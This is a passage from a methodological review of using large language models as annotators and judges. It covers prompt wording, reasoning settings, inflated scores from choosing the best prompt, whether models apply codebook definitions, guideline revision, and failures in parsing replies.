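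Thakur and colleagues suggest that weaker judges can't follow many instructions at once. The best judges did well with almost no instructions because they already judged trivia answers the way the guidelines require. Such a match is less likely on a task with unusual rules, so this experiment probably understates how much guidelines can help.

*LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (Camporese, Massacci and Gong, 2026) used 263 comments by students who had searched program code for vulnerabilities. Four annotators divided up the comments, labelled them for features such as whether a comment names a variable or describes a possible attack, and reviewed one another's labels. GPT-5, Claude 4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max then each replaced one annotator at a time for nine of these features.

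The team designed four prompts to follow the way human annotators learn such a task. The first only described the task and named the features. The second added definitions and examples, and the third added other annotators' labels for other comments. The fourth added pairs of similar comments with opposite labels and a researcher's explanation of the difference. Average kappa was, in order, 0.37, 0.42, 0.35 and 0.42, so the additions after the second prompt brought no overall gain.

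The step from names to definitions, which Camporese and colleagues call the only significant improvement, is not significant by their own standard. Its p-value is 0.037, above the threshold of 0.017 they set to allow for several comparisons. The step from the third prompt to the fourth is significant, with a p-value of 0.004, but it only regains the performance lost with the third prompt. Even this recovery is uncertain, because in the final round the models labelled only comments on which the human annotator and reviewer had agreed, and those were probably easier.

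The model mattered much more than the prompt. With the last prompt, kappa was 0.26 for GPT-5 and 0.61 for Qwen3-Max. The models had to fill in a whole spreadsheet at once instead of judging one comment at a time. With the third prompt, GPT-5 marked every comment as naming a variable, which looks more like trouble with the spreadsheet than a misreading of the definition.

Added instructions can bring consistent gains that are small on average. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 64 prompt variants and found that explicit classification rules increased agreement with human labels the most, by about 0.03.

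### Labels or numbers

In Atreja and colleagues' experiment, asking for probabilities reduced ChatGPT's and PaLM 2's accuracy on every task. Compliance often fell too, most sharply for Falcon on news frames, from 83% to 19%. Some replies gave every label the same score, and others gave scores that added up to more than 1. PaLM 2's compliance on sentiment was an exception. It often answered "negative" when the permitted labels were "very negative" and "somewhat negative", but did so less when it had to score each label.

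The human annotators in this study chose labels, so asking the model for probabilities gave it a different and harder task. The results are a reason to ask models for the same type of answer the annotators gave, whether a label or a rating. They don't show that models can't use a five-point scale.

### The ban on explanations

JUDGE-BENCH's instruction "Do not explain your answer" is useful because a one-word reply is easy to parse and resembles a human annotator's single click. It also leaves the model less room to reason, which can lower agreement with human annotators, depending on the task and the model.

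Bavaresco and colleagues tested a second prompt with nine models on the full collection. It kept the task instructions but asked the model to think step by step and end with a fixed sentence stating its answer. The table gives the average over datasets for four of the models, first with short answers and then with reasoning.

| Model | Category labels (kappa) | Ratings (Spearman correlation) |
|---|---|---|
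| GPT-4o | 0.28 → 0.24 | 0.50 → 0.48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.28 → 0.26 | 0.43 → 0.43 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.22 → 0.21 | 0.43 → 0.41 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.21 → 0.09 | 0.38 → 0.32 |

On average, reasoning didn't help and sometimes hurt. For GPT-4o and Gemini, model updates could explain part of the change, because the team ran the reasoning prompts four to six months after the others. More than half of GPT-4o's loss on category labels comes from one grammar dataset, where its kappa fell from 0.47 to −0.04. To save time, the team had tested GPT-4o on only a tenth of that dataset's items.

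Reasoning produced one very large gain that is not visible in the averages, on LLMBar pairs in which the worse answer is written to fool a model judge. Llama 3.1 70B's kappa on these pairs rose from 0.46 to 0.92, and GPT-4o's rose from 0.58 to 0.67. Weaker models got no such benefit, and Mixtral 8x7B's kappa fell from 0.06 to −0.07. Reasoning seems to help when a first impression is misleading and the model is capable enough to correct it.

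Some of the losses from reasoning first may come from the final sentence the prompt required. In ROSCOE, people judged the reasoning a model had written to answer questions. On the part based on CosmosQA, a reading test, GPT-4o's kappa on category labels fell from 0.16 to −0.29 when it reasoned first, but its correlation with human ratings of the same texts stayed at 0.57. If reasoning had made GPT-4o worse at judging these texts, both scores should have dropped. The prompt required an ending of the form "Therefore, {label} is correct", which a model could easily take as a verdict on the original question instead of on the reasoning. A kappa well below zero is also more consistent with this kind of systematic confusion than with careless judging.

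When Atreja and colleagues asked for an explanation, their standard prompts told the model to give its answer on the first line and the explanation on the second. A language model writes its reply in order, so an explanation that follows the label can't improve it. The request still changed the labels. ChatGPT called 20% of film reviews neutral when asked only for a label and 54% when also asked for an explanation. Human annotators called 18% neutral. Perhaps the model chose labels that would be easy to defend, but the experiment doesn't show why the labels changed.

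Asking for explanations improved compliance in several cases. Falcon's compliance rose from 34% to 55% on rumors, and PaLM 2's from 78% to 92% on sentiment. A team using a weak model might get more usable labels this way, but it should check whether the mix of labels has shifted.

Many current models can reason in a separate passage before they reply, so a short visible answer no longer rules out reasoning. The researcher can often choose how much the model reasons. In *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2026), a judge prompt allowed only a single digit as the answer. GPT-5.4-mini reached a kappa of 0.92 against manual labels at high reasoning and 0.88 at low. The test set was probably small, since five of the ten judge settings scored exactly 0.92 or 0.88, so the difference could reflect only one or two items. Both scores are still high for a judge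 that could not show its reasoning in the answer.

Hidden reasoning also makes the comparison with people fairer, because annotators think before they answer but aren't asked to write their thoughts down. The reasoning setting then belongs in the method description, next to the prompt. Telling a model to skip reasoning may not reliably replace that setting. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) examines how models can keep reasoning when told not to.

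### Why wording matters even if none is best

No type of prompt in these experiments was best across all tasks and models. Human definitions raised ChatGPT's accuracy by 15 points on news frames but did not improve it on rumors. Asking for explanations lowered its accuracy by 12 points on news frames and raised it by 4 on rumors. Wording still makes a difference. Large effects in opposite directions can average out to almost nothing across tasks and models, but a researcher usually works with only one task and one model.

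Corrections and new errors can also cancel out within a single dataset. Suppose a new wording changes a judge's verdict on 10 of 100 items, correcting five errors and introducing five others. The judge's agreement with people stays the same. The changes are harmless if the researcher needs only the agreement score, but they can matter a great deal if the labels are used in further analysis, for example to compare two groups of writers.

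Judges from 2026 still change their verdicts when a prompt is reworded. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 judges on four tasks. To separate the effect of wording from randomness, it compared each judge's consistency across paraphrases with its consistency when the identical prompt was repeated. On questions of factual accuracy, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.990 with the repeated prompt and 0.960 with paraphrases. For one Gemini Flash model, the figures were 0.996 and 0.896. Rewording reduced consistency in almost every case, and most of all in judgments of coherence. These scores compare each judge only with itself, so they don't show which wording agrees best with people. Some apparent sensitivity to wording may also come from the parser rather than the judge, a possibility that *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) examines.

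Chiang and Lee got more reassuring results for story ratings when they tried two additions to the original instructions for text-davinci-003. In one, they told the model that it was a human worker hired to rate the story, and in the other, they asked it to explain its decision. No average rating moved by more than 0.25 points on the five-point scale, and human-written stories still scored higher than GPT-2's on all four attributes. Chiang and Lee concluded that comparisons remain meaningful as long as every story is rated with the same instructions.

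Chiang and Lee's likability ratings show why that condition is essential. With the original prompt, human-written stories averaged 3.99 and GPT-2's 3.84. With the request for an explanation, the averages were 4.15 and 3.98. If one team had rated the human stories with the first prompt and another had rated GPT-2's with the second, the difference would have been 0.01 instead of at least 0.15. Chiang and Lee didn't check whether either addition changed the model's agreement with the teachers on individual stories, so the stable averages could hide changes like those in the example of 100 items.

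### Choosing the wording that scores best

Since wording matters and no type of prompt is reliably best, it is reasonable to try several prompts and keep the one that agrees best with the human labels. However, the chosen prompt's score on those same labels will usually be too high, because the highest-scoring prompt tends to be one that was lucky with those particular items.

Suppose ten wordings are equally good, and each would agree with people on 80% of an unlimited supply of items. On a test of 100 items, the standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. Some wordings will score above 80% by luck and others below. The expected excess of the highest score is approximately

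excess = m × √(1 − r) × standard error

Here m is the expected value of the highest of k random draws from a standard normal distribution, where k is the number of wordings. It is 1.16 for five wordings and 1.54 for ten. The correlation r measures how much the scores of different wordings rise and fall together from one test set to another. The scores usually move together somewhat, because all the wordings are tested on the same easy and hard items.

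If the prompts' scores were uncorrelated (r = 0), the best of the ten prompts would score about 86%, although its true agreement is 80%. With r = 0.75, it would score about 83%. If human annotators reached 82% on the same measure, the model would appear to beat them only because the best score was selected. With 1,000 items and r = 0.75, the overestimate would shrink to about 1 point.

Tests of this size are common. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of how people work with coding agents, tested 9 to 11 models with 2 to 4 paraphrased prompts for each labelling task, against the same 100 human labels. If every model received every paraphrase, each task produced at least 18 scores. The highest would reflect luck as well as real differences in ability between the models, so it would be too optimistic as an estimate of the expected accuracy of that model and prompt.

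Gradual revision causes the same problem. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) advises researchers to study the disagreements, revise the prompt, run it again and keep a log of each version with its agreement score. Readers can then see how many attempts came before the final prompt, but the log doesn't correct the final score, since every revision was based on the same human labels. To correct it, the researcher needs to set some labelled items aside at the start and use them only once, after choosing the prompt.

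Scoring a selected prompt on held-out items keeps the selection from inflating the score, but the comparison with human annotators is still uneven. The annotators worked from one set of instructions, and nobody tried ten versions on them to find the one that produced the best agreement, so the model has had help that they didn't get. A team that wants to compare people and models therefore has a good reason to use the annotators' instructions verbatim, even though the human wording isn't reliably better. Those instructions existed before anyone saw the model's answers, so the researcher could not have tuned them to those answers.

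A researcher who uses a verbatim prompt still has to choose details such as the format instruction and the reasoning setting, and should fix these in advance too. A few paraphrases written before the test can show how much the result depends on wording. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses five similar prompts to score each answer and checks whether at least three of them give the same score. In a comparison with human annotators, the main result would come from the verbatim prompt, with a range around it from the paraphrases.

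## Whether models apply the written rules, and what revising the rules does

A model given the annotators' rules verbatim may not use them. The word "protest" appears so often in training text that a model can label news reports as protests without using any definition in the prompt. The definition and the model's general idea of a protest lead to the same label on most items, but to different labels on borderline cases, which are the main reason projects write definitions.

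### One word, several definitions

*Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) illustrates the problem with two projects that code political events. The Crowd Counting Consortium (CCC), which records protests in the United States, includes rallies in support of a person or an issue. CAMEO, a scheme for coding political events in news reports, excludes gatherings in support of a person or policy from its protest class. A rally for a candidate should therefore get different labels under the two codebooks. A model that relies on its own idea of a protest will give it the same label under both, so at least one will be wrong.

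*What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025), a later paper by the same two researchers, compares four protest codebooks and finds many such differences. ACLED, a dataset on political violence and protest, requires at least three participants and excludes labor strikes, while CAMEO treats strikes as a kind of protest. Annotators' questions about such cases would alert a researcher to a gap in the definition, but a model given only the word "protest" labels every text without asking any.

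### Halterman and Keith's tests

*Codebook LLMs* divides the use of a codebook with a model into five stages, numbered from 0:

0. Write the definitions and put the codebook into a format that both people and models can read.
1. Run tests of the model that need no human labels.
2. Label a small set of texts by hand and measure how well the model agrees.
3. Study the errors by removing parts of the codebook, running further tests and reading the model's replies.
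4. If agreement is still too low, fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on human-labelled examples.

In the format proposed for stage 0, each category has a label and a short definition, followed by clarifications of what else belongs, negative clarifications of what doesn't, and optional examples of both. BFRS, one of the three test datasets, covers political violence in Pakistan. Its codebook defines a riot as a violent clash between sizeable groups, or a single crowd that turns violent. A clarification adds that neither group can be a state force, and a negative clarification puts a clash between students and police in a different category, violent political demonstrations.

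Halterman and Keith compared this format with the original codebooks, to which they added only the word "Label" before each category name. They measured agreement with F1, which combines two shares. For a given category, precision is the share of the model's uses of the label that match the human label, and recall is the share of the human uses that the model finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

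The table shows the average score across categories, weighted by how common each category is. The first figure in each cell is for the original codebook and the second is for the restructured one. The last column gives the score for always choosing the most common label.

| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence in Pakistan (BFRS) | 0.55 → 0.57 | 0.44 → 0.53 | 0.16 |
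| US protests (CCC) | 0.48 → 0.61 | 0.51 → 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Party manifestos | 0.21 → 0.19 | 0.14 → 0.15 | 0.03 |

With the original protest codebook, neither model beat a judge that gave every text the same label. Restructuring the codebook raised their scores by 13 or 14 points, so a verbatim prompt would have made the models look much worse at the task. Layout may not explain the whole gain, because the restructuring also produced short definitions that the original codebook didn't contain in that form.

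The framework includes seven behavioural tests, which change the prompt in a controlled way and check whether the resulting labels are as expected. The four that need no human labels check whether the model uses only permitted labels, can name a category when given its definition copied from the codebook, can label examples copied from the codebook, and gives the same labels when the categories are reordered.

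The other three tests check more directly whether models use the definitions. In one, Halterman and Keith added a note to a category saying that it does not apply if the document discusses an elephant, and added a sentence about elephants to the document. The model should reject the category only when both the note and the sentence are present, and it passes only if it is right in all four combinations. Another test replaces the category names with uninformative ones such as "LABEL_1". The last swaps the original names, so that each appears above another category's definition.

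Halterman and Keith tested four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, all from 2024 or earlier. Three did well on the first three tests, but OLMo 7B did so poorly that the team dropped it. All four changed some labels when the order of the categories changed. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the two models that went on to the last three tests, did poorly on the elephant test and lost accuracy when the category names became uninformative or misleading. The team also read Mistral's replies and found similar failures in ordinary use. For example, it labelled a sentence supporting education funding as support for welfare, although the codebook excludes education from the welfare category.

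Small models still had these weaknesses in 2026. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) gave four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters increasingly detailed rules for sorting political events into 15 categories. The average macro F1 rose from 0.457 with category names alone to 0.633 with definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases. But reversing the order of the entries in the detailed codebook changed 21.2% of the labels, even though accuracy rose only from 0.619 to 0.625.

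*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) repeated the swap test on Halterman and Keith's three datasets, using ten rearrangements of the definitions. Mistral 7B followed the swapped definitions for 3% to 13% of texts, depending on the dataset, and gave the original label for 21% to 56%. Most of its other answers matched neither. The much larger Llama 3.3 70B, tested on 200 protest reports with a single rearrangement, followed the swapped definitions for 24.5% and gave the original label for 57%.

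The swap test is harsher than anything a real codebook requires. A person told to write "riot" for every assassination would probably make mistakes too, but He and colleagues, who ran a similar test, didn't give it to human coders. Their swapped prompts also still contained some of the original names, so the models received contradictory instructions. More importantly, the test measures whether a model accepts a new name for a familiar category. A model could fail it and still apply a rule that changes what a category covers, such as one that excludes education from welfare.

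Mishra and colleagues' results on fine-tuning are harder to dismiss. In Halterman and Keith's study, fine-tuning raised Mistral's F1 on the Pakistan reports from 0.53 to 0.82. But when Mishra and colleagues swapped the label definitions, fine-tuning raised the share of answers that kept the original labels in all six combinations of model and dataset, by 5 to 29 percentage points. It reliably increased the use of the supplied definitions in only one. A model can therefore come closer to a project's labels by learning how the project labelled texts in the past, without following its written rules more closely.

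### Current models and rival definitions

A more realistic test keeps the category's name but replaces its definition with one that another project uses. Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, did this with three recent models and six concepts. The models labeled each text as included, excluded or indeterminate. The team also paraphrased some definitions without changing their rules, to measure how many labels change with wording alone. The table shows the average share of 3,249 protest texts whose label changed.

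| Model | Rival definition | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 39.5% | 5.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 44.1% | 8.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 47.1% | 12.0% |

Rival definitions changed four to seven times as many labels as paraphrases did. Running an identical prompt again changed 5% of Claude Sonnet 5's protest labels, so some of its changes were random, but far too few to explain the difference.

Individual cases suggest that the models were using the specific rules. One text describes about a dozen people outside a high school who wanted a school board member to resign. All three models included it under ACLED's definition, which requires three participants, and excluded it under a definition that requires 50, giving that minimum as their reason. When CCC's 2024 codebook stopped counting labor strikes, nearly all the switches between "include" and "exclude" were to "exclude". Claude Sonnet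 5 switched 309 texts to "exclude" and 14 to "include".

The models still made mistakes that a careful reader of the definitions would avoid. Two definitions of assassination differed only in that one required the attack to succeed. Any text that meets the stricter definition must also meet the looser one, yet the models rejected under the looser definition 4.5% to 9.6% of the texts they had accepted under the stricter one. This check needs no human labels, and Mamaev and colleagues had none. Their main results show that definitions affect the labels of current models, but do not show how often those labels are right.

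Low sensitivity to definitions is also hard to interpret. For hate speech, rival definitions changed only 3% to 5% of labels. Mamaev and colleagues suggest that if rival definitions change about as many labels as paraphrases do, it is a sign that the model relies on its own notion of the concept. But no model labelled more than 3.3% of these randomly drawn texts as hate speech under any definition, so the definitions may disagree on few of them. The protest texts, in contrast, were chosen to include many borderline cases.

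A model that responds to a definition can still be influenced by its own concept when it labels. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, asked nine somewhat older models to explain in their own words what makes content toxic. Models whose explanations were closer to a dataset's definition tended to label that dataset more accurately, with a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between datasets. Adding definitions, examples or automatically refined prompts corrected only 34.8% of the errors the models made when given just the task's name. A definition from the wrong dataset changed the labels without lowering the models' stated confidence, so researchers can't use that confidence to detect a poor fit between the model and the rules.

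Label definitions seem to matter more on tasks where a model's general knowledge is less reliable. *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues, 2025) found that models often relied on their own understanding in general tasks, and that explicit definitions helped more in specialist tasks.

### What annotators learn in training

A model given only the written rules would lack some of what annotators know, even if it applied every rule perfectly. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) describes a codebook for deciding whether politicians' statements about European summits claim credit, share credit, shift blame or only describe the outcome. After several rounds of training and revision, the original coders reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78. Independent coders who worked from the released codebook reached only about 0.43. The two groups may have differed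 in other ways, but the gap suggests that much of the original team's agreement came from training and discussion that the codebook doesn't record.

The annotation of disease names shows what written guidelines can leave out. The NCBI Disease Corpus, a set of 793 medical abstracts, marks "tumor" as a disease because its annotators based their idea of a disease partly on MeSH, a standard medical vocabulary that lists "tumor" and "cancer" as synonyms. GPT-4o tended to skip the word. It also missed "DM", the abbreviation MeSH uses for myotonic dystrophy because "MD" already stands for muscular dystrophy. *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators*, the first of two studies by Kim and co-workers on this problem, argues that the need for training is a sign that guidelines are incomplete.

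### Revising guidelines from a model's errors

The 2025 study imitates annotator training with GPT-4o. The model labels five abstracts using the original guidelines, and a program scores its labels against the reference labels. If the average score is below 0.8, GPT-4o writes a report on the errors and their likely causes and revises the guidelines. In a separate version, a human expert analyzes the errors and revises the guidelines with the help of the model's report.

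The score here is strict F1, which counts a disease mention as correct only if its start, end and category all match the reference. The corpus has four categories: specific diseases, classes of disease such as "cancer", modifiers such as "breast cancer" in "breast cancer families", and composite mentions that name several diseases in one phrase.

| Strict F1 | Bare prompt | Original guidelines | Revised by the model | Revised by a human |
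|---|---|---|---|---|
| All mentions | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| All mentions, ignoring category | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Specific diseases | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Disease classes | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Modifiers | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| Composite mentions | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.07 |

The paper's figures show a rise from 0.36 to 0.58. The original guidelines contributed 10 of those 22 points, and the human revision added the other 12. The model's revision added 4 points to the original guidelines' score. The paper's discussion, however, credits the guidelines with the whole rise.

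The human reviser's advantage over the model came from sorting mentions into categories. When categories don't count, the human revision scored slightly lower than the model's, at 0.71 against 0.73. Most of the gain was in modifiers, while the score for composite mentions fell sharply. The recall figures for composite mentions are all multiples of 0.05, so there were probably only about 20 of them, and a few changed answers could change that score a lot. The paper doesn't say whether the scores include the five abstracts used for revision. Including them would make the revised guidelines look better than they are.

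Kim and colleagues made the procedure more systematic in 2026 and kept the test documents separate. The revision loop uses ten documents and works as follows:

1. The model labels the ten documents according to the current guidelines.
2. A program computes strict F1 against the reference labels. The loop ends if the score reaches 0.9 or the latest revision brought no improvement, in which case that revision is discarded.
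3. The program groups the disagreements by the predicted and the reference category and selects the largest group. A mention that the model missed entirely counts as a disagreement between "no entity" and the reference category.
4. The model compares these errors with cases it labelled correctly and describes what sets them apart.
5. It turns the description into one general rule that states when to apply a label, with an explicit exception.
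6. It inserts the rule into the guidelines, with instructions not to change the result for cases that were already correct. The loop then starts again.

The final guidelines were tested on 100 other documents from each of three medical collections. The NCBI corpus covers diseases, BC5CDR covers chemicals and diseases, and BioRED covers six types of entity, including genes. The last column of the table gives the probability of a gain at least as large as the observed one if revising the guidelines made no difference.

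| Collection and model | Bare prompt | Original guidelines | Revised guidelines | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI, GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.076 |
| NCBI, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.041 |
| NCBI, DeepSeek | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| BC5CDR, GPT-5 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| BC5CDR, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.035 |
| BC5CDR, DeepSeek | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
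| BioRED, GPT-5 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.0002 |
| BioRED, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.041 |
| BioRED, DeepSeek | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.28 |

The original guidelines improved every score, with the largest gain on the NCBI corpus, whose four categories are specific to that project. This is good evidence for giving models the annotators' guidelines in specialist work, at least when the models are capable. In a pilot test on smaller models, the original guidelines lowered Llama 3 8B's F1 from 0.10 to 0.07, and the revised guidelines lowered it further, to 0.05.

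The evidence for revision is weaker. Kim and colleagues call Gemini's gains statistically significant, but they used one-sided tests, which can detect only improvement. Two-sided tests would roughly double the p-values and put all three of Gemini's above the usual threshold of 0.05. With nine comparisons, a strict correction for multiple testing would lower the threshold to about 0.006, and only GPT-5's gain on BioRED would pass. Still, all nine scores rose, so a small general benefit is plausible, although the models were tested on the same documents, so the nine results aren't independent.

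New rules also caused new errors. In its first round on the NCBI corpus, GPT-5 missed seven disease classes in the ten documents and left many conditions in lists unmarked, such as those in "microcephaly, mental retardation, and short stature". It wrote a rule for marking each condition in such a list, and the number of missed disease classes fell to one. But it then also marked "copper accumulation", which the reference does not label, in a sentence about the features of a hereditary disorder.

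### Revision and comparability

Revising the prompt seems to give up the fairness that justified copying the annotators' instructions, because the model no longer reads the same text they did. Revision may still bring the model's information closer to that of annotators who trained on practice documents, since they didn't work from the text alone. It would give the model an advantage over crowd workers who received a page of instructions and no feedback.

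Revising the rules could also fit the prompt to errors in the reference labels. Tai and Li found nearly identical reports in the Pakistan dataset, each describing security forces destroying the houses or hideouts of suspected militants. Some were labeled as attacks on civilians and others as attacks on armed groups. A rule written to reproduce those labels would encode an inconsistency rather than a convention the annotators had learned.

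To avoid this, Tai and Li have a person read five to ten documents for each common type of error before changing the codebook. The reader decides whether the model broke a clear rule, the reference label is doubtful, the codebook is unclear, or the case needs a new rule that can't be derived from the existing definition. They revise the codebook only when it is unclear. In the Pakistan codebook, for example, the definition of assassination required deliberate targeting, but a clarification extended the label to any case where "a body is found with bullet wounds" or other signs of violence. Tai and Li added the targeting condition to the clarification, moved unexplained killings to the category "Other", and rewrote that category's vague entry.

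They then tested Llama 3.3 70B on 1,045 reports not used in the revision. F1 for "Other" rose from 0.429 to 0.535, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.031 to 0.185 for the gain. Held-out items like these, and Kim and colleagues' 100 separate documents, can show that a rule works beyond the examples it was based on, but not that the annotators knew the rule. The held-out labels come from the same project and share its systematic mistakes, so a rule that describes such a mistake would raise the held-out score too.

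A revision that adds missing information to a codebook should help more than one model. The revisions that Tai and Li developed with Llama also raised Gemma 4 31B's F1 for "Other" by 0.052. In the credit-claiming codebook, however, a revision based on Gemma's errors raised Gemma's F1 for shared credit by 0.044 but lowered Llama's average over all categories by 0.035. That revision looks more like an adjustment to Gemma than a repair of the codebook.

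A test with people would be more informative. A researcher could recruit annotators new to the project, randomly give half of them the original text and half the revised one, and have them all label the same held-out items. If the revised text brought people closer to the reference labels, it would contain something useful that the original lacked. If it helped only the model, it would mainly be correcting the model's habits. Tai and Li recognize that having people apply both versions would be a stronger test, but neither their paper nor the two guideline studies includes such a test. Notes from the original training sessions, if they survive, could also show whether the annotators had learned a particular rule.

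Without such evidence, the score under the original guidelines is safer to compare with human annotators, and a score under revised guidelines needs a separate label. The original guidelines often provide most of the gain. On the NCBI corpus, GPT-5 gained 30 points over the bare prompt, 27 of them from the original guidelines. BioRED was the exception, where GPT-5 gained about 2 points from the original guidelines and another 5 from revision.

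## How a reply is read, and the ways it fails to give a judgment

A parser has to turn a model judge's reply into a label or rating, a step that annotators skip when they click a button, so parsing errors affect only the model's side of the comparison. Some of these errors leave the researcher without a judgment, while others produce a judgment the model never gave and are harder to notice.

### From reply to recorded judgment

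Suppose a judge must rate a story from 1 to 5. Its reply goes through five steps before it reaches the researcher's data:

1. The model generates text until it finishes or reaches the length limit.
2. The program receives the text, usually with a code that gives the reason generation stopped.
3. The parser searches the text for a judgment, for instance by taking the first number or the word after "Score:".
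4. The program checks whether the result is a permitted answer, here a whole number from 1 to 5.
5. It records the rating or marks the reply as invalid.

The table gives an invented example of each common failure. The last column shows the result of taking the first number in the reply, which is roughly what Chiang and Lee's parser did.

| Failure | Example reply | First number |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | I can't rate material of this kind. | none |
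| Explanation without a verdict | The 2 main characters are vivid, but the plot drifts. | 2 |
| Score outside the scale | 7 | 7 |
| Range instead of a number | Somewhere between 3 and 4. | 3 |
| Truncation | The story opens well, and I would give it a | none |
| Conflicting verdicts | Score: 4. But the ending fails, so my score is 2. | 4 |
| Well-formed but empty output | {"reason": "", "score": null} | none |

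This parser finds nothing in the refusal, the truncated reply or the empty output, and the check in step 4 rejects the 7. The other three replies yield the permitted ratings 2, 3 and 4, so they would count as valid although the model didn't clearly give any of these ratings. Taking the last number instead would read the conflicting reply as a 2, which is probably right, but it would also read "Score: 4. I took off 1 point for the ending" as a 1.

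A reply can fit more than one category. On the medical-safety questions in JUDGE-BENCH, Bavaresco and colleagues found that models often gave explanations, copied part of the prompt or tried to be helpful instead of choosing a label. The five-token limit for proprietary models probably also cut off many of these replies before it was clear whether a label would follow.

A refusal may also show up only in the code that gives the reason the model stopped. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a Claude judge that refused to score two safety items in a Portuguese test, whatever answer it was grading. The provider's software flagged each refusal this way. *JudgeSense* records flagged refusals separately from malformed replies. The distinction is useful because a better parser may recover a judgment from a malformed reply but not from a refusal.

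### How often judges fail

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven judges rate answers to benchmark questions from 1 to 10. The judges were to reply with a single whole number, in at most 16 tokens. The parser rejected replies with no number, a number outside the scale, or several numbers with no clear sign of which was the score. The last four columns of the table divide each judge's invalid responses by cause. A verbal grade is a phrase such as "well done" in place of a number.

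| Judge | Invalid responses | Verbal grade | Outside the scale | Range | Truncated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.6% | 31% | 24% | 14% | 31% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.1% | 28% | 21% | 11% | 40% |
| Qwen3 14B | 1.8% | 22% | 19% | 12% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.6% | 30% | 22% | 14% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.4% | 27% | 25% | 16% | 32% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.1% | 35% | 28% | 19% | 18% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.9% | 42% | 26% | 21% | 11% |

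The truncation figures are not quite consistent. Xu and colleagues attribute 47% of Qwen3 14B's invalid responses to truncation, which would be about 0.85% of all its replies, but they report that only 0.4% reached the length limit. The figures for Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.3 70B have smaller discrepancies of the same kind. The overall failure rates are therefore more reliable than the breakdown by cause.

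A single number is about the easiest format a judge can be asked to write. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) asked twelve judges to compare two responses on five criteria in a single reply, in seven languages. Llama 3.1 8B had failed on 2.6% of replies in Xu and colleagues' test, but here 25.7% of its expected verdicts were missing or unreadable. GPT-4o mini's failure rate was about the same as before, at 0.7%. The valid response rate, counted per verdict, ranged from 62.7% for Phi-4-mini to 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A low failure rate on a simple task is therefore weak evidence of how a small model will perform on a more complicated one.

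Language and prompting method can also change the failure rate drastically. In *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (Katzy, Huang and colleagues, 2026), eight judges assessed computer-written code comments in Dutch, English, Greek, Polish and Chinese, and had to reply in JSON, a text format with named fields. Some replies contained malformed JSON, some repeated text until they reached the 10,000-token limit, and some were refusals that broke the format. One judge, gpt-oss-20b, failed on more than 20% of prompts. Qwen3-VL-235B produced readable JSON in most settings but often failed in Greek when asked to reason step by step.

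With the same step-by-step prompt, Qwen3-VL-235B also returned well-formed JSON with empty fields in more than 60% of its Polish replies and more than 80% of its Dutch ones. A check for valid JSON would accept all of these, so the program also needs to check that required fields, such as an overall quality label, have content. Other fields can be correctly empty, such as a list of mistakes when a code comment has none.

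Each reply in this study covered five comments, so one unreadable reply could lose five judgments. Overall, step-by-step reasoning produced the highest agreement with the human experts, though by a small margin, so a researcher who looked only at agreement might choose a method that fails badly in some languages.

### Length limits and hidden reasoning

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) reports a pilot study in which Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 compared pairs of answers and gave their verdicts in ordinary text. About 24% of Gemini's replies were unreadable, compared with almost none of Claude's. The unreadable replies had reached the 4,096-token limit before giving a verdict, although an explanation for this prompt normally takes a few hundred tokens. Ayyagari attributes this to a known generation bug in which a model repeats the same text until something stops it. The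 pilot had also set Gemini's reasoning allowance to the minimum, and Ayyagari thinks a normal allowance would probably have prevented the problem. The 24% figure is therefore a poor guide to how Gemini performs under its usual settings.

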